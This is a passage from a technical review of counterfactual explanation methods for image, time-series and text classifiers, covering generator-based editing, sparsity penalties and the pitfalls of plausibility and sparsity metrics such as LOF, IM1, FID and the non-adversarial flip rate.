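Here $c_k$ is the amount of the concept in the original picture, and $c_k'$ is the largest or smallest amount found in a set of real pictures. A diffusion model then turns $z'$ back into a picture, using noise saved from the original so that the pose and layout stay the same.

To choose the directions that matter to a classifier, DiDAE fits a linear approximation of it, $P(z) = w^{\top}z + b$. Reaching the approximation's decision boundary along direction $v_k$ takes a move of $|P(z)/(w^{\top}v_k)|$. For example, if $P(z)$ is 2 and $w^{\top}v_k$ is 0.5, the move is 4, and DiDAE skips the direction if real images allow a move of only 3. It turns each remaining edit into an image and runs the real classifier on it. An edit counts as verified only if the classifier's answer changes and the encoder's output shows that the concept moved in the intended direction.

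They applied this to a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, using a public dictionary of 6,144 directions. A direction for the car body ranked above the directions for railway tracks, with 40 verified changes of class, and graffiti. The pictures showed that the direction automatically labelled "tracks" actually represented a central view along a receding track. Retraining the classifier with these counterfactuals raised its average accuracy across the groups with and without tracks from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent.

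DiDAE is sparse in concepts rather than pixels. It takes each edit to the limit of the real data instead of looking for the smallest edit. It can find only what its dictionary contains. The train classifier used a different encoder from the dictionary, so the classifier may rely on cues that have no direction in the dictionary.

### Classifier or generator?

The main objection to all these methods is that the counterfactual may show correlations the generator has learned instead of the classifier's reasons. Suppose increasing one number in a generator's code makes hair blonder and eyes bluer at the same rate, and one classifier responds only to hair while another responds only to eyes. The gradient with respect to the code is the same for both classifiers, so both get the same counterfactual, and nobody could tell from it which feature each classifier uses.

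Zeid and Bender report that their high-resolution edits for a blond-hair classifier also changed the eye colour, and they conclude that the method had identified blue eyes as a confounding feature. Blue eyes and blond hair do occur together in the data, but Stable Diffusion 3 has probably learned the same association from its own training pictures, so it could have changed the eyes even if the classifier ignored them. Changing only the eyes and running the classifier again would show whether it uses eye colour.

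An unrestricted pixel search on an ordinary classifier returns mostly noise, which is a good reason to use a generator. But that noise doesn't show that any particular readable edit from a generator is correct, and checking this requires a classifier whose reasons are known.

Bender and colleagues made artificial pictures of a square on a plain background. The classifier was supposed to judge the brightness of the square, but the background had a similar brightness in the training data, and the classifier learned to use the background instead. They then removed parts of SCE one at a time. In the table, "transfer" is the share of successful edits that also change the answer of a second network trained to imitate the classifier. "Main cue" compares how often the edits change the background with how often the classifier relies on it, so 100 is ideal. "Repair" is the share of the classifier's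 errors that disappear after retraining with the counterfactuals.

| Version of SCE | Validity (%) | Transfer (%) | Main cue (%) | Repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 93.4 |
| Without the generator | 48.5 | 41.4 | 55.1 | 32.8 |
| Without smoothed gradients | 2.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Without L1 and repainting | 100 | 93.6 | 25.8 | 68.7 |

The generator made the edits more faithful to the classifier. Without it, the edits showed the main cue about half as often. Leaving out the sparsity steps lowered this rate by even more, although every edit still reached the target class. Restoring unchanged regions therefore helps identify the cue as well as making the image cleaner.

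A second test added a copyright-like tag to the corner of face photographs so that the tag correlated with smiling. All the methods used the same kind of diffusion model, so the generator alone can't explain differences between them.

| Method | Validity (%) | Transfer (%) | Repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 37.8 |
| DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 8.3 |
| SCE | 94.0 | 100 | 69.6 |

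Most of DiME's edits changed the classifier's prediction but not that of a model that imitates it, so searching through a generator does not rule out adversarial examples. SCE has an advantage in the transfer column because it follows the gradient of another model that imitates the classifier. The repair column is more independent because it measures accuracy on real photographs.

Zeid and Bender kept the generator fixed and varied only the source of the gradient. With the ordinary gradient of a blond-hair classifier, 44.4 per cent of the successful edits also changed the prediction of a smoothed copy of the classifier. With the gradient of a smoothed classifier, 86.7 per cent did. The result therefore depends on the classifier's gradient as well as the generator. However, the smoothed copy used to evaluate the edits was trained in much the same way as the one used to guide them, so the size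 of the improvement is uncertain.

Some evidence suggests that a generator's training data also matter. In one set of tissue images, all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. A generator trained only on these images has no examples of malignant tissue from the second hospital. SCE-LITE-HQ, with a generator pretrained on tissue images, repaired 47.9 per cent of the classifier's errors, compared with 22.2 per cent for SCE. Zeid and Bender attribute the improvement to the more varied data used to pretrain the generator. They may be right, but the two methods also differ in other ways, so a better test would change only the generator.

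Repair scores also depend on the experimental set-up. In the SCE experiments, DiME repaired 9.3 per cent of the errors on the pictures of squares. When Bender, Kunz and colleagues repeated the comparison for DiDAE, DiME repaired 69.1 per cent, while SCE stayed at about 90 per cent and DiDAE reached 77.0 per cent. The evidence that using a generator helps is stronger than the evidence for the exact ranking of the methods that use one.

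None of these experiments covers a cue that the generator can't produce. If a generator was trained only on clean digits, no search over its codes will add the scanner mark that a classifier relies on. Two additional runs can show the generator's influence in a particular case. The first repeats the search from the same starting noise with the weight on the classification loss set to zero, so any remaining changes come from the generator or the other loss terms. The second keeps the generator and replaces the classifier with one trained on random labels. If the edits look the same as before, they provide little information about the original classifier. To test a cue that the generator may be unable to produce, one can paste it into a few pictures by hand and check whether the classifier's prediction changes.

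## Adapting the method to time series and text

Sensor recordings and sentences need different kinds of sparsity from photographs. Neighbouring readings in a recording depend on each other, so changing a few isolated readings usually creates spikes that no real process would produce. A sentence's features are words rather than numbers, so a search can't move a word a short distance along a gradient.

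### Sparsity over segments and channels

A time series often has several channels, such as acceleration in three directions, and each reading in each channel is one feature. In *What-If Explanations Over Time*, Schlegel and Seidl (2026) give the example of an edited heart recording with an abrupt peak, which a user would find implausible. A sparsity rule for time series should therefore count changed segments or channels rather than single readings.

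The group lasso does this. *Machine Learning Advances for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) gives its formula for regression coefficients, and the same formula works for the change $\delta$ to an input:

$$\sum_{g} \sqrt{|g|}\;\|\delta_g\|_2$$

Here $\delta_g$ lists the changes in group $g$, and $|g|$ is the number of readings in it. A group can be a segment of time, a channel, or all the channels of one sensor.

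For example, a series of nine readings can be divided into three segments of three. One edit adds 0.6 to the middle reading of each segment, and another adds 0.6 to every reading in the second segment.

| Measure | Three scattered changes | One three-step segment |
|---|---|---|
| Changed readings (L0) | 3 | 3 |
| L1 distance | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| L2 distance | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Changed segments | 3 | 1 |
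| Group penalty | 3.12 | 1.80 |
| Sum of jumps between neighbouring changes | 3.6 | 1.2 |

The three ordinary distances are the same for both edits. An L1 proximal step with a threshold of 0.4 also leaves three changes of 0.2 in both cases. The group version reduces the length of each segment's vector of changes, here by $0.4\sqrt{3} \approx 0.69$. Each scattered change has a length of 0.6, so all three disappear, while the continuous segment keeps three changes of 0.2.

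The result depends on where the segments begin and end. If the continuous edit starts one reading earlier, it straddles two segments and its group penalty rises to 2.51, although its shape is the same. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) also points out that even segment-level changes can introduce abrupt discontinuities. The sum of jumps in the last row is a useful second penalty because it doesn't depend on segment boundaries.

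*Diverse Counterfactual Explanations for Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (2022) considers recordings with more than about ten channels, where even an edit of fewer than ten time steps is hard to interpret if it changes every channel. Its gradient search therefore adds an L1 penalty on a vector with one entry per channel.

### SPARCE

*Generating Sparse Counterfactual Explanations For Multivariate Time Series* (Lang, Ilg and colleagues, 2022) introduces SPARCE, which trains a generative adversarial network to produce the changes directly. The generator takes a recording and outputs a change for every reading. The discriminator is trained against the generator to distinguish the edited recordings from real ones of the target class, and a fixed classifier checks the class of the edited recordings. During training, the classifier's input gradient passes back through the edited recording to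 the generator's weights. After training, producing a counterfactual takes one run of the generator.

The generator's last layer makes exact zeros easy to produce. For each reading it computes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and sets the change to

$$\delta = \max(0, a) - \max(0, b)$$

If $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is −0.2, the reading rises by 0.5. If both are negative, the reading doesn't change. An ordinary output layer would almost never leave a reading unchanged, because it would have to output exactly zero.

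The generator's loss has five weighted terms. Two encourage realism and the target class. The other three are the L1 distance, the L0 distance and a smoothness term, $\sum_t \|\delta^{t+1} - \delta^{t}\|_2$, which adds up how much the change $\delta^t$ differs from one time step to the next.

Lang and colleagues tested SPARCE on three data sets in 2022. The first has 1,975 ball-catching trials by healthy people and by patients with autism or ataxia, a movement disorder. Each trial has 20 features at 60 time steps, and the generator may change the catcher's posture but not the ball's position. The second has phone-sensor recordings of people walking, jogging and using stairs, with 12 features at 100 steps. The third is artificial, with 50 features at 50 steps, and only a known block of readings determines the class. CounteRGAN, the most similar competing method, also generates changes but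 has neither the special layer nor the L0 and smoothness terms.

| Data and method | Classification error | Average change per reading | Changed readings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching, CounteRGAN | 0.00 | 0.12 | 100 |
| Catching, SPARCE | 0.01 | 0.09 | 27 |
| Phone sensors, CounteRGAN | 0.00 | 0.33 | 100 |
| Phone sensors, SPARCE | 0.04 | 0.22 | 22 |
| Artificial, CounteRGAN | 0.01 | 0.59 | 100 |
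| Artificial, SPARCE | 0.00 | 0.40 | 30 |

SPARCE changes far fewer readings, but the comparison exaggerates the gap because it counts a reading as changed however small the change. The main results also favour SPARCE because, for all three data sets, they use the target class with the sparsest edits. Turning catching trials into those of healthy people, for example, changed 27 per cent of the readings, compared with 42 per cent for autism and 47 per cent for ataxia.

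Lang and colleagues also ran a gradient search modelled on Wachter's. It changed every reading and had classification errors between 0.24 and 0.99. However, it started from random values instead of the original recording and had no proximal step, so these results are weak evidence of how well a direct search could do.

The special layer accounts for most of the sparsity. On the catching data, SPARCE changed 32 per cent of the readings without the L0 and smoothness terms, 33 per cent with L0 alone and 27 per cent with both. The L0 count has no useful gradient, which may explain why it contributed so little. On the artificial data, the edits matched the block that determines the class better with both terms off, because that block has abrupt edges. A smoothness penalty therefore suits body movements better than signals that change abruptly.

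The evidence for plausibility is weaker. On the artificial data, Lang and colleagues judged realism from two-dimensional plots of real and edited recordings. On the catching data, they found that SPARCE preserved distances between body parts better than the other methods, but they did not check joint angles. *TriShGAN* (2025), which proposes a competing generator, reports that SPARCE was less robust on some other data sets.

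### Masking the gradient by segment or sensor

A direct gradient search can also work in segments. *GALACTIC* (Fragkathoulas, Palpanas and Psaroudaki, 2026) uses such a search to explain why a time series belongs to a cluster. It trains a classifier to reproduce the clusters and searches with the classifier's gradient. In the experiments, the clusters were the data sets' own classes, so the results also apply to ordinary classification.

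1. Divide the series into segments at the points where its behaviour changes.
2. Shuffle the values of one segment among the series in a cluster and measure how much the classifier's accuracy changes. Repeat this for every segment.
3. Set a mask $w$ to 1 in the segments with the largest effects, typically those above the 75th percentile, and to 0 elsewhere. The preferred version combines the important segments of the original and target clusters.
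4. Multiply the gradient by $w$ at every step, so that the search can't change anything outside the mask.

On heartbeat recordings with 96 readings, this approach reached the target in 95 per cent of cases and changed an average of 5 segments and 47 readings. The local version of Glacier, an earlier gradient method that discourages changes to unimportant regions without forbidding them, reached the target in 33 per cent of cases and changed 20 segments and all 96 readings.

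Changing half of a heartbeat is still a large edit. The search begins by adding a little noise to every reading inside the mask, and no later step resets the small changes to zero. A proximal step inside the mask could reduce the number of changed readings. The mask is also shared by a whole cluster or subgroup, so it can exclude the segment that mattered for an unusual recording.

*Adaptive Group-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Time-Series Rehabilitation Data* (Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues, 2026) groups channels by body part instead. The data come from 31 patients with knee problems, who wore eight sensors while exercising. Each sensor has three channels for acceleration and three for rotation, giving 48 channels in 16 groups. The search blends a faulty exercise with the most similar correct one, and each group has a gate between 0 and 1 that multiplies its share of the blend. Penalties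 push most gates towards 0, and gradient steps adjust the gates and the blend together.

| Method | Success (%) | Changed groups | Changed channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-CELS, no groups | 90.0 | 11.2 | 23.2 |
| Gates, most successful version | 94.7 | 8.2 | 18.0 |
| Gates, sparsest version | 88.7 | 5.2 | 11.5 |

The gates reduce the number of groups, but the 4.7-point difference in success is 7 of 150 recordings from a single run. Chukwu and colleagues grouped the edits to make them clearer, but they did not ask physiotherapists whether the grouping helped.

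### Adversarial time series

An edit limited to a few segments can still be adversarial. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) observes that searches over time series often exploit weak spots in the decision boundary, as they do with images. Kostrzewa, Galus and Zięba (2026), in *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations*, counter this with a penalty on the distance to ten real examples of the target class. They measure this distance with dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses the time axis to align two series before comparing them, so a peak that comes slightly late adds little to the distance. The ordinary version takes the minimum distance over all alignments, and they replace this minimum with a smooth approximation that has a gradient everywhere.

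On CBF, a data set of artificial curves in three shapes, the new method's edits always changed the class, while those from M-CELS did so only 23 per cent of the time. The new method made larger edits, with an average L1 distance of 9.9 compared with 1.5 for M-CELS, but the M-CELS edits looked like adversarial attacks. Proximity and plausibility therefore conflict in time series as well. The new method's edited curves were closer to real examples, with a warping distance of 0.19 compared with 2.40 for M-CELS, but its search minimises nearly the same quantity. On a separate outlier test, both methods scored at least 98 per cent.

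Success rates for the older methods vary widely between experiments. On CBF, Glacier's success rate was 36 per cent in experiments by Kostrzewa and colleagues but less than 1 per cent in those by Fragkathoulas and colleagues. A new method's lead over such a baseline may be due in large part to the settings used.

### Why a gradient step lands between words

A text classifier first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector called an embedding. The classifier's output has a gradient with respect to this vector, but only a limited set of vectors corresponds to actual tokens.

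Suppose a film review contains the word "dull", with the two-number embedding (0.2, 0.1), and the gradient of the loss for "positive" at that word is (−1, −2). A gradient step of size 0.1 moves the embedding to (0.3, 0.3), which is not the embedding of any word. Rounding to the nearest word may return "dull" every time the search repeats the step. A larger step may reach another word, but that word may not lower the loss.

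The first remedy is to estimate the effect of each complete replacement. If $g_i$ is the gradient at position $i$, and $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the embeddings of the old and new words, then

$$\ell(x_{i:\,a \to b}) - \ell(x) \ \approx\ g_i^{\top}(e_b - e_a)$$

| Replacement for "dull" | Embedding | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| slow | (0.4, 0.0) | 0.0 |
| funny | (1.0, 0.2) | −1.0 |
| moving | (0.9, 0.8) | −2.1 |

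*HotFlip* (2017) introduced this kind of estimate to attack a classifier that takes individual characters as input. One backward pass provides the gradients for every position. As *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains, the exact alternative is to run the classifier on every possible swap. A 200-word review with a 50,000-word vocabulary would require ten million runs.

Replacing a word is a large change, so the estimate can be far off. If the loss in the example is 1.6, it can't fall by the estimated 2.1, because this loss is never negative. The method should therefore use the estimate only to shortlist replacements, then run the classifier on each one.

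The best-scoring word may also make no sense in the sentence. *OutFlip* (2021) adapts the method to whole words and requires the new word to have a similar meaning and the same part of speech as the original. The part-of-speech rule is also useful for counterfactuals, but the meaning rule suits attacks better, since an edit that turns a negative review into a positive one has to change its meaning.

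### MiCE

The second remedy uses gradients only to choose which words to change and leaves the new wording to a language model. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, use T5, a language model that can fill gaps in a text. They first train it on texts with masked words, giving it the class label along with each text, so that it learns wording that fits the label. The search then works as follows:

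1. Compute the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to each token's embedding, and rank the tokens by the sum of the gradient's absolute values.
2. Mask the highest-ranked tokens, put the target label in front of the text, and let T5 generate 15 versions.
3. Run the classifier on each version. Use a binary search over the masked share, up to 55 per cent, to find a small share that is enough to change the class.
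4. If no version reaches the target, keep the three most promising ones and repeat, for at most three rounds.

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on film reviews, newsgroup posts on six topics, and multiple-choice questions about a passage. The classifiers were versions of RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019. They measured edit size as the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the original.

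| Data | Success, gradient masks (%) | Edit size (%) | Success, random masks (%) | Edit size (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100 | 17.3 | 100 | 25.7 |
| Newsgroups | 99.2 | 26.1 | 96.8 | 37.8 |
| Multiple choice | 91.5 | 33.1 | 79.9 | 44.0 |

The gradient makes the edits smaller on all three data sets and clearly raises the success rate on the hardest one, but an edit of 17.3 per cent still changes about 40 words in a 230-word review. On 76 reviews that people had also edited, MiCE changed 17.9 per cent of the words and people changed 14.9 per cent. MiCE changed only about 30 per cent of the tokens that people changed. This low overlap isn't necessarily a fault, because people were changing the review's meaning, while MiCE was changing the classifier's prediction.

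When T5 was not given the label during training or editing, its edits to film reviews grew from 17.3 to 36.9 per cent, a larger increase than random masking caused. Much of MiCE's ability to keep edits small therefore comes from what T5 has learned about positive and negative wording. As with image generators, some of the resulting changes may have no effect on the classifier. Undoing the changes one at a time and rerunning the classifier would show which ones. Ross and colleagues note that MiCE doesn't guarantee that every part of an edit is necessary.

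### Newer language models

Later work often uses a large language model to write the counterfactual directly. *iFlip* (2026) refines such edits through repeated feedback and tests them with three open models of 7, 32 and 70 billion parameters. One of its baselines prompts a model to change the label with as few edits as possible. Prompting doesn't require gradients, but the model gets no direct information about which words affected the classifier.

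*Truth or Twist?* (2025) reports that large language models now classify text about as accurately as fine-tuned models like RoBERTa. Researchers therefore increasingly use the same model to write counterfactuals and to judge whether the label has changed. This is a valid test if that model is the classifier under study. Otherwise it shows only that the model's own label changed, and the edited text still has to be run through the actual classifier. MiCE's success rates come from much smaller classifiers, so they don't show how well gradient-chosen masks would work on large language models.

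Using robust classifiers is the part of the image method least certain to transfer to time series and text. Adversarial training made image gradients more readable, but the time-series experiments and MiCE all explain classifiers trained without it. For text, even the definition of a small change is unclear, because replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

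## Measuring sparsity and plausibility

A method's rank can depend as much on the score used as on the edits it makes. In 2025, Bender and colleagues compared four methods for changing the predicted hair colour in photographs of faces, and SCE had the highest sparsity. In October 2026, Bender, Kunz and colleagues compared the same four methods on the same attribute, and SCE had the lowest sparsity. The two comparisons used different classifiers and different definitions of sparsity.

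It helps to test a counterfactual in a fixed order, starting with the measurements that leave least room for dispute.

1. Run the explained classifier on the saved counterfactual. If it doesn't predict the target class, record a failure and stop.
2. Count the changed features and measure the total change.
3. Compute a plausibility score, and compute the same score for real examples of the target class and for known junk.
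4. Run a second classifier, trained to imitate the first, and check whether it also predicts the target class.

Validity comes first because an untouched photograph is perfectly plausible and has no changed features, but it explains nothing.

### Validity and the size of the edit

Validity takes one run of the classifier on the saved file, and the target probability belongs next to the yes-or-no answer.

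L0 favours edits that touch few features, however large the changes are. It also counts changes too faint to see. Ignoring changes smaller than half a brightness step, or 1/510 of the range, removes the faintest ones, which an ordinary image file can't store. But 25 scattered pixels still get the same count as a 25-pixel stroke.

L1 favours a small total change, regardless of how many features change. It also depends on the scale of the data. For their tabular experiments, Schut and colleagues scaled the inputs to their own method to between 0 and 1, but gave the prototype method inputs with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The two methods' L1 distances can be compared only after they are converted to the same scale.

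Bender, Kunz and colleagues don't report distances because, they argue, an edit made of many faint changes scores well but gives the user no information. This is a good reason not to treat a short distance as a sign of quality, but a weaker reason to leave the distance out, since their own sparsity score doesn't measure the size of the edit.

### Hoyer sparsity

Their score applies to learned features. An encoder turns the original and the counterfactual into lists of $d$ numbers, such as the amount of blondness or smiling in a face, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the lists. The Hoyer sparsity is

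$$H(\Delta) = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \|\Delta\|_1/\|\Delta\|_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

$H$ is 1 if only one learned feature changes and 0 if all of them change equally. For $\Delta = (3, 4, 0, 0)$, the L1 length is 7, the L2 length is 5 and the ratio is 1.4, so $H = (2 - 1.4)/(2 - 1) = 0.6$. The change $(0.03, 0.04, 0, 0)$ also gets 0.6, although it might only be encoder noise.

The 2025 comparison used a different formula. It finds the feature with the largest absolute change, divides the average absolute change of all the other features by that largest change, and subtracts the result from 1. The table applies both formulas to an edit that changes one feature by 3 and another by 4, as the number of unchanged features in the encoder increases.

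| Features in the encoder | Hoyer sparsity | 2025 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The same edit can count as sparse or dense depending on how many features the encoder has. For faces, the 2025 comparison used 40 attributes, while the 2026 comparison used only blondness and maleness. An edit that changes both hair colour and sex changes only two of the 40 attributes, but everything the two-feature encoder measures. The smaller feature set probably explains much of the drop in SCE's score, from 79.3 to 29.5 out of 100.

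The choice of encoder can also favour one method. In 2026, Bender, Kunz and colleagues used a face encoder that had been fine-tuned on the same annotations that defined the editing directions of their own method, DiDAE. They acknowledge that this helps DiDAE, but they found no independent encoder reliable enough to use instead.

### Local Outlier Factor

The Local Outlier Factor (LOF), used in the S-CFE comparison, turns the densities around a point and around its neighbours into a ratio. Let $N(p)$ be the $k$ real examples nearest to a point $p$. For each neighbour $o$, let $r(p,o)$ be the distance between $p$ and $o$ or the distance from $o$ to its own $k$-th neighbour, whichever is larger. Then

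$$\rho(p) = \frac{k}{\sum_{o \in N(p)} r(p,o)}, \qquad \mathrm{LOF}(p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N(p)} \frac{\rho(o)}{\rho(p)}$$

Values near 1 indicate an inlier, and values well above 1 an outlier.

The result depends heavily on which examples count as possible neighbours. Suppose inputs have one feature, $k$ is 2, and the target is class B. Class A has real examples at 0, 1 and 2, and class B has them at 8, 9 and 10.

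| Counterfactual | LOF, all examples | LOF, class B only |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.90 | 3.73 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| 8.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

If a faulty classifier assigns the point 2.1 to class B, that point is an adversarial example because it is right next to the examples of class A. Yet LOF computed over all the examples gives it about the same plausibility as 8.5, which lies among real members of class B. LOF should therefore use only neighbours from the target class.

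The local outlier factor (LOF) on raw pixels is as insensitive to adversarial changes as other density estimates, so for photographs it is better to compute it on an encoder's features.

Schut and colleagues considered a related test, which checks whether a path connects the counterfactual to a real training example without crossing the decision boundary. They rejected it because it requires filling the space around the counterfactual with sample points, which is impractical with many features.

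### IM1 and IM2

IM1 and IM2 use autoencoders, on the assumption that an autoencoder trained on one class rebuilds members of that class best. With $y$ for the original class, $y'$ for the target class and a tiny $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero,

$$\mathrm{IM1} = \frac{\|x' - \mathrm{AE}_{y'}(x')\|_2^2}{\|x' - \mathrm{AE}_{y}(x')\|_2^2 + \epsilon}, \qquad \mathrm{IM2} = \frac{\|\mathrm{AE}_{y'}(x') - \mathrm{AE}(x')\|_2^2}{\|x'\|_1 + \epsilon}$$

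where AE without a subscript is an autoencoder trained on all the classes. Lower is better for both. The description that Schut and colleagues give in words disagrees with their printed formulas about which autoencoders to use. In words, IM1 divides by the error of the all-class autoencoder, and in their formula for IM2, the original class replaces the target class. A published score therefore needs its exact formula.

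A picture gets a better IM1 score when it looks more like the target class than the original class. Because IM1 is a ratio, a picture that looks like neither class can still score well. The errors in this table are invented.

| Picture | Error of the 4-autoencoder | Error of the 9-autoencoder | IM1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 4 | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Half-faded 9 | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Static | 200 | 200 | 1.0 |

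In the 2021 comparison of greedy methods on digits, the average IM1 scores ranged from 0.98 to 1.12. These are all close to 1, the score for an image that both autoencoders reconstruct equally well or equally badly. Reporting the two errors as well as their ratio would distinguish these cases.

IM2 has a more basic fault: it compares two reconstructions with each other, but not with the image they reconstruct. If both autoencoders turn a strange shape into the same tidy digit, IM2 is zero. Its denominator also grows with the amount of ink, so an image can get a lower score just because it contains more ink.

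In 2021, Schut and colleagues tested IM1 and IM2 with autoencoders trained on digits. They used real training digits of the target class as ideal counterfactuals and random images from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, as implausible ones. IM1 differed significantly between the two groups. IM2 did not, even though the autoencoders had probably trained on the same digits used as ideal counterfactuals, which should have made the groups easy to separate. A low IM2 is therefore not evidence of plausibility. The result for IM1 is a difference between averages, so it doesn't show that IM1 can tell whether an individual image is plausible.

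### The AnoGAN score

Höltgen and colleagues borrowed this plausibility score from research on anomaly detection and computed it with a generative adversarial network:

$$A(x') = \min_z\ \|G(z) - x'\|_1 + 0.1\,\|\phi(G(z)) - \phi(x')\|_1$$

The generator $G$ turns a code $z$ into a picture, and $\phi$ gives the features that the discriminator computes in one of its later layers. A gradient search for the best code can end in a poor local solution and give a good picture a bad score, so Höltgen and colleagues ran the search from three random starting points, with at most 4,000 steps.

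The score passed the checks that Höltgen and colleagues ran in 2021. A randomly chosen digit scored better than a randomly chosen EMNIST character 91.3 per cent of the time, and better than a randomly chosen picture of clothing 99.8 per cent of the time. But a counterfactual with a few altered pixels is much closer to a real digit than a picture of a shoe is, and they describe these results as general sanity checks only.

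The autoencoder reconstructions averaged 14.64, better than the 15.44 for real digits. The gap of 0.80 is smaller than the reported variation of 2.04 in the real digits' score, so it is weak evidence that reconstructions score better. Even a tie would be a problem, because any method whose output resembles a generative model's would then have an advantage.

The score also varies a lot with the digits involved. In six randomly chosen examples, DeDUCE's edits scored between 12.2 and 25.6. The two lowest scores were for turning a 4 into a 9, which needs little more than a stroke across the top. A method tested on easy pairs of digits can therefore get a better average score than one tested on difficult pairs, even if it is no better a method.

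### Fréchet Inception Distance

FID uses an image network's features to compare the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of two sets of pictures:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. FID can't score a single explanation, and a few terrible pictures among thousands of good ones barely affect it. Estimating the covariances also takes many pictures. Boreiko and colleagues generated 10,000 counterfactuals from test photographs for each score, and warn against comparing the results with the FID scores of image generators.

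When the edits start from ordinary test photographs, changing almost nothing also improves the FID score. The three corrections used in the earlier comparisons differ in how well they work.

| Correction | Effect on a method that changes nothing |
|---|---|
| Edit one half of the photographs and compare with the other half | Still scores well, but no longer gains from sharing pixels with the reference set |
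| Start from photographs unlike the training data | Scores badly, because the pictures stay unusual |
| Compare only with real pictures of the target class | Scores badly, because the pictures still show the original class |

Comparing counterfactuals with the target class is the most direct test of plausibility, but it requires enough real images of each class. Boreiko and colleagues averaged their scores on unusual photographs and test photographs. A method can do well on one set simply by leaving the photographs unchanged, and the average can hide this, so it is better to report both scores.

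### The non-adversarial flip rate

None of the plausibility scores shows whether an edit exploits a weakness peculiar to one classifier. A second classifier can. Bender, Kunz and colleagues train a copy to reproduce the outputs of the explained classifier $f$, starting from different random weights. With $N$ inputs and $f_2$ for the copy, the non-adversarial flip rate is

$$\mathrm{NAFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf 1\big[f(x'_i) = y'_i\big]\;\mathbf 1\big[f_2(x'_i) = y'_i\big]$$

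where each bracket counts as 1 if it is true and 0 otherwise. The related non-adversarial rate, called transfer in the earlier tables, divides by the number of successful edits instead of by $N$. If 120 of 200 edits change the classifier's answer and 90 of those also change the copy's, validity is 60 per cent, the non-adversarial rate is 75 per cent and the flip rate is 45 per cent.

The difference matters when a method rarely succeeds. On the artificial pictures of squares, 58.4 per cent of ACE's successful edits also changed the copy's prediction, but its non-adversarial flip rate was only 1.2 per cent. Bender, Kunz and colleagues also allowed two attempts per input and counted the one with the higher target probability, which gives a method more chances to succeed than a single run would.

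Agreement between the two classifiers doesn't show that an edit is meaningful. Some adversarial patterns work on many networks, and a method that returned the same typical picture of the target class for every input would get a perfect flip rate. Disagreement isn't conclusive either, because the copy may have failed to learn a real quirk of the original. How often the two agree on unedited test pictures indicates how much disagreement to expect.

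The 2026 comparison illustrates the first problem. On the blond-hair task, SCE scored 96.5 per cent on both rates, while DiDAE scored 58.9 and 82.7 per cent. But when Bender, Kunz and colleagues inspected every edit for sixteen randomly drawn faces, many of SCE's had masks and textures that don't belong on a natural face. The copy accepted these edits as often as the original classifier did.

That judgement comes from the researchers' own inspection of a single run, in a paper that proposes a competing method. They say a blinded study with people is still needed. However, Sidney Bender is the first author of both methods' papers, so this isn't simply one group criticising another's work.

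### Comparing scores with human judgement

The participant study by Boreiko and colleagues allows a small check of FID. Participants rated the L1.5 edits realistic most often, then L2 and then L1, and average FID gives the same order. Another version of the paper reports lower percentages (38.2, 33.8 and 23.5) but the same order.

This is encouraging but weak evidence, because two rankings of three items agree by chance one time in six. L1.5 scored higher than L2 in realism with a p-value of 0.02, but the test treats every answer as independent, even though the same 18 people rated all the pictures. The raters were also all machine-learning researchers.

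The AnoGAN score agreed less well with how the images looked. In one example, Höltgen and colleagues thought all four methods had turned a 4 into a good counterfactual 9, but the scores ranged from 5.5 to 18.4. A reader may therefore be unable to see differences of a few points between methods, like those in their main results.

### Why averages need success rates

Most sparsity averages include only successful edits, so a method can improve its average by failing on difficult inputs. Suppose there are five easy inputs and five hard ones. Method A changes 10 pixels on each easy input and 50 on each hard one, for an average of 30. Method B changes 20 pixels on each easy input and fails on all the hard ones, for an average of 20. B looks sparser, although A changes half as many pixels on every input that both methods solve.

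Experiments show the same effect. When Bender and colleagues removed the gradient smoothing from SCE, it succeeded on only 2 per cent of the pictures of squares but got a perfect sparsity score. In the same experiments, ACE succeeded on 3.4 per cent of the squares, with a non-adversarial rate of 100 and a sparsity of 99.5. Retraining with ACE's edits fixed none of the classifier's errors.

Restricting the averages to inputs that every method solves, as in the DeDUCE comparison, removes this bias but gives a method no credit for solving inputs that others fail on. It can also leave few cases to compare. When Höltgen and colleagues tuned REVISE, it failed on more than 75 per cent of trials with the strongest distance penalty, so they dropped that setting. With a weaker penalty of 1, it failed on 22 to 26 per cent, and the average L1 distances were between 54 and 59. Lowering the penalty to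 0.1 reduced failures to between 12 and 16 per cent but raised the distances to between 85 and 91.

A better summary is the share of all attempted inputs that a method solves within a given limit on edit size, with failures counted as unsolved at every limit. In the example above, with a limit of 15 pixels, A solves half of the inputs and B solves none. With a limit of 50, A solves all of them and B solves half.

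### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Differences in the classifier, the targets or the confidence threshold can easily be larger than the differences between methods.

- Classifier: a comparison of methods should use one classifier, and a comparison of classifiers should use one method.
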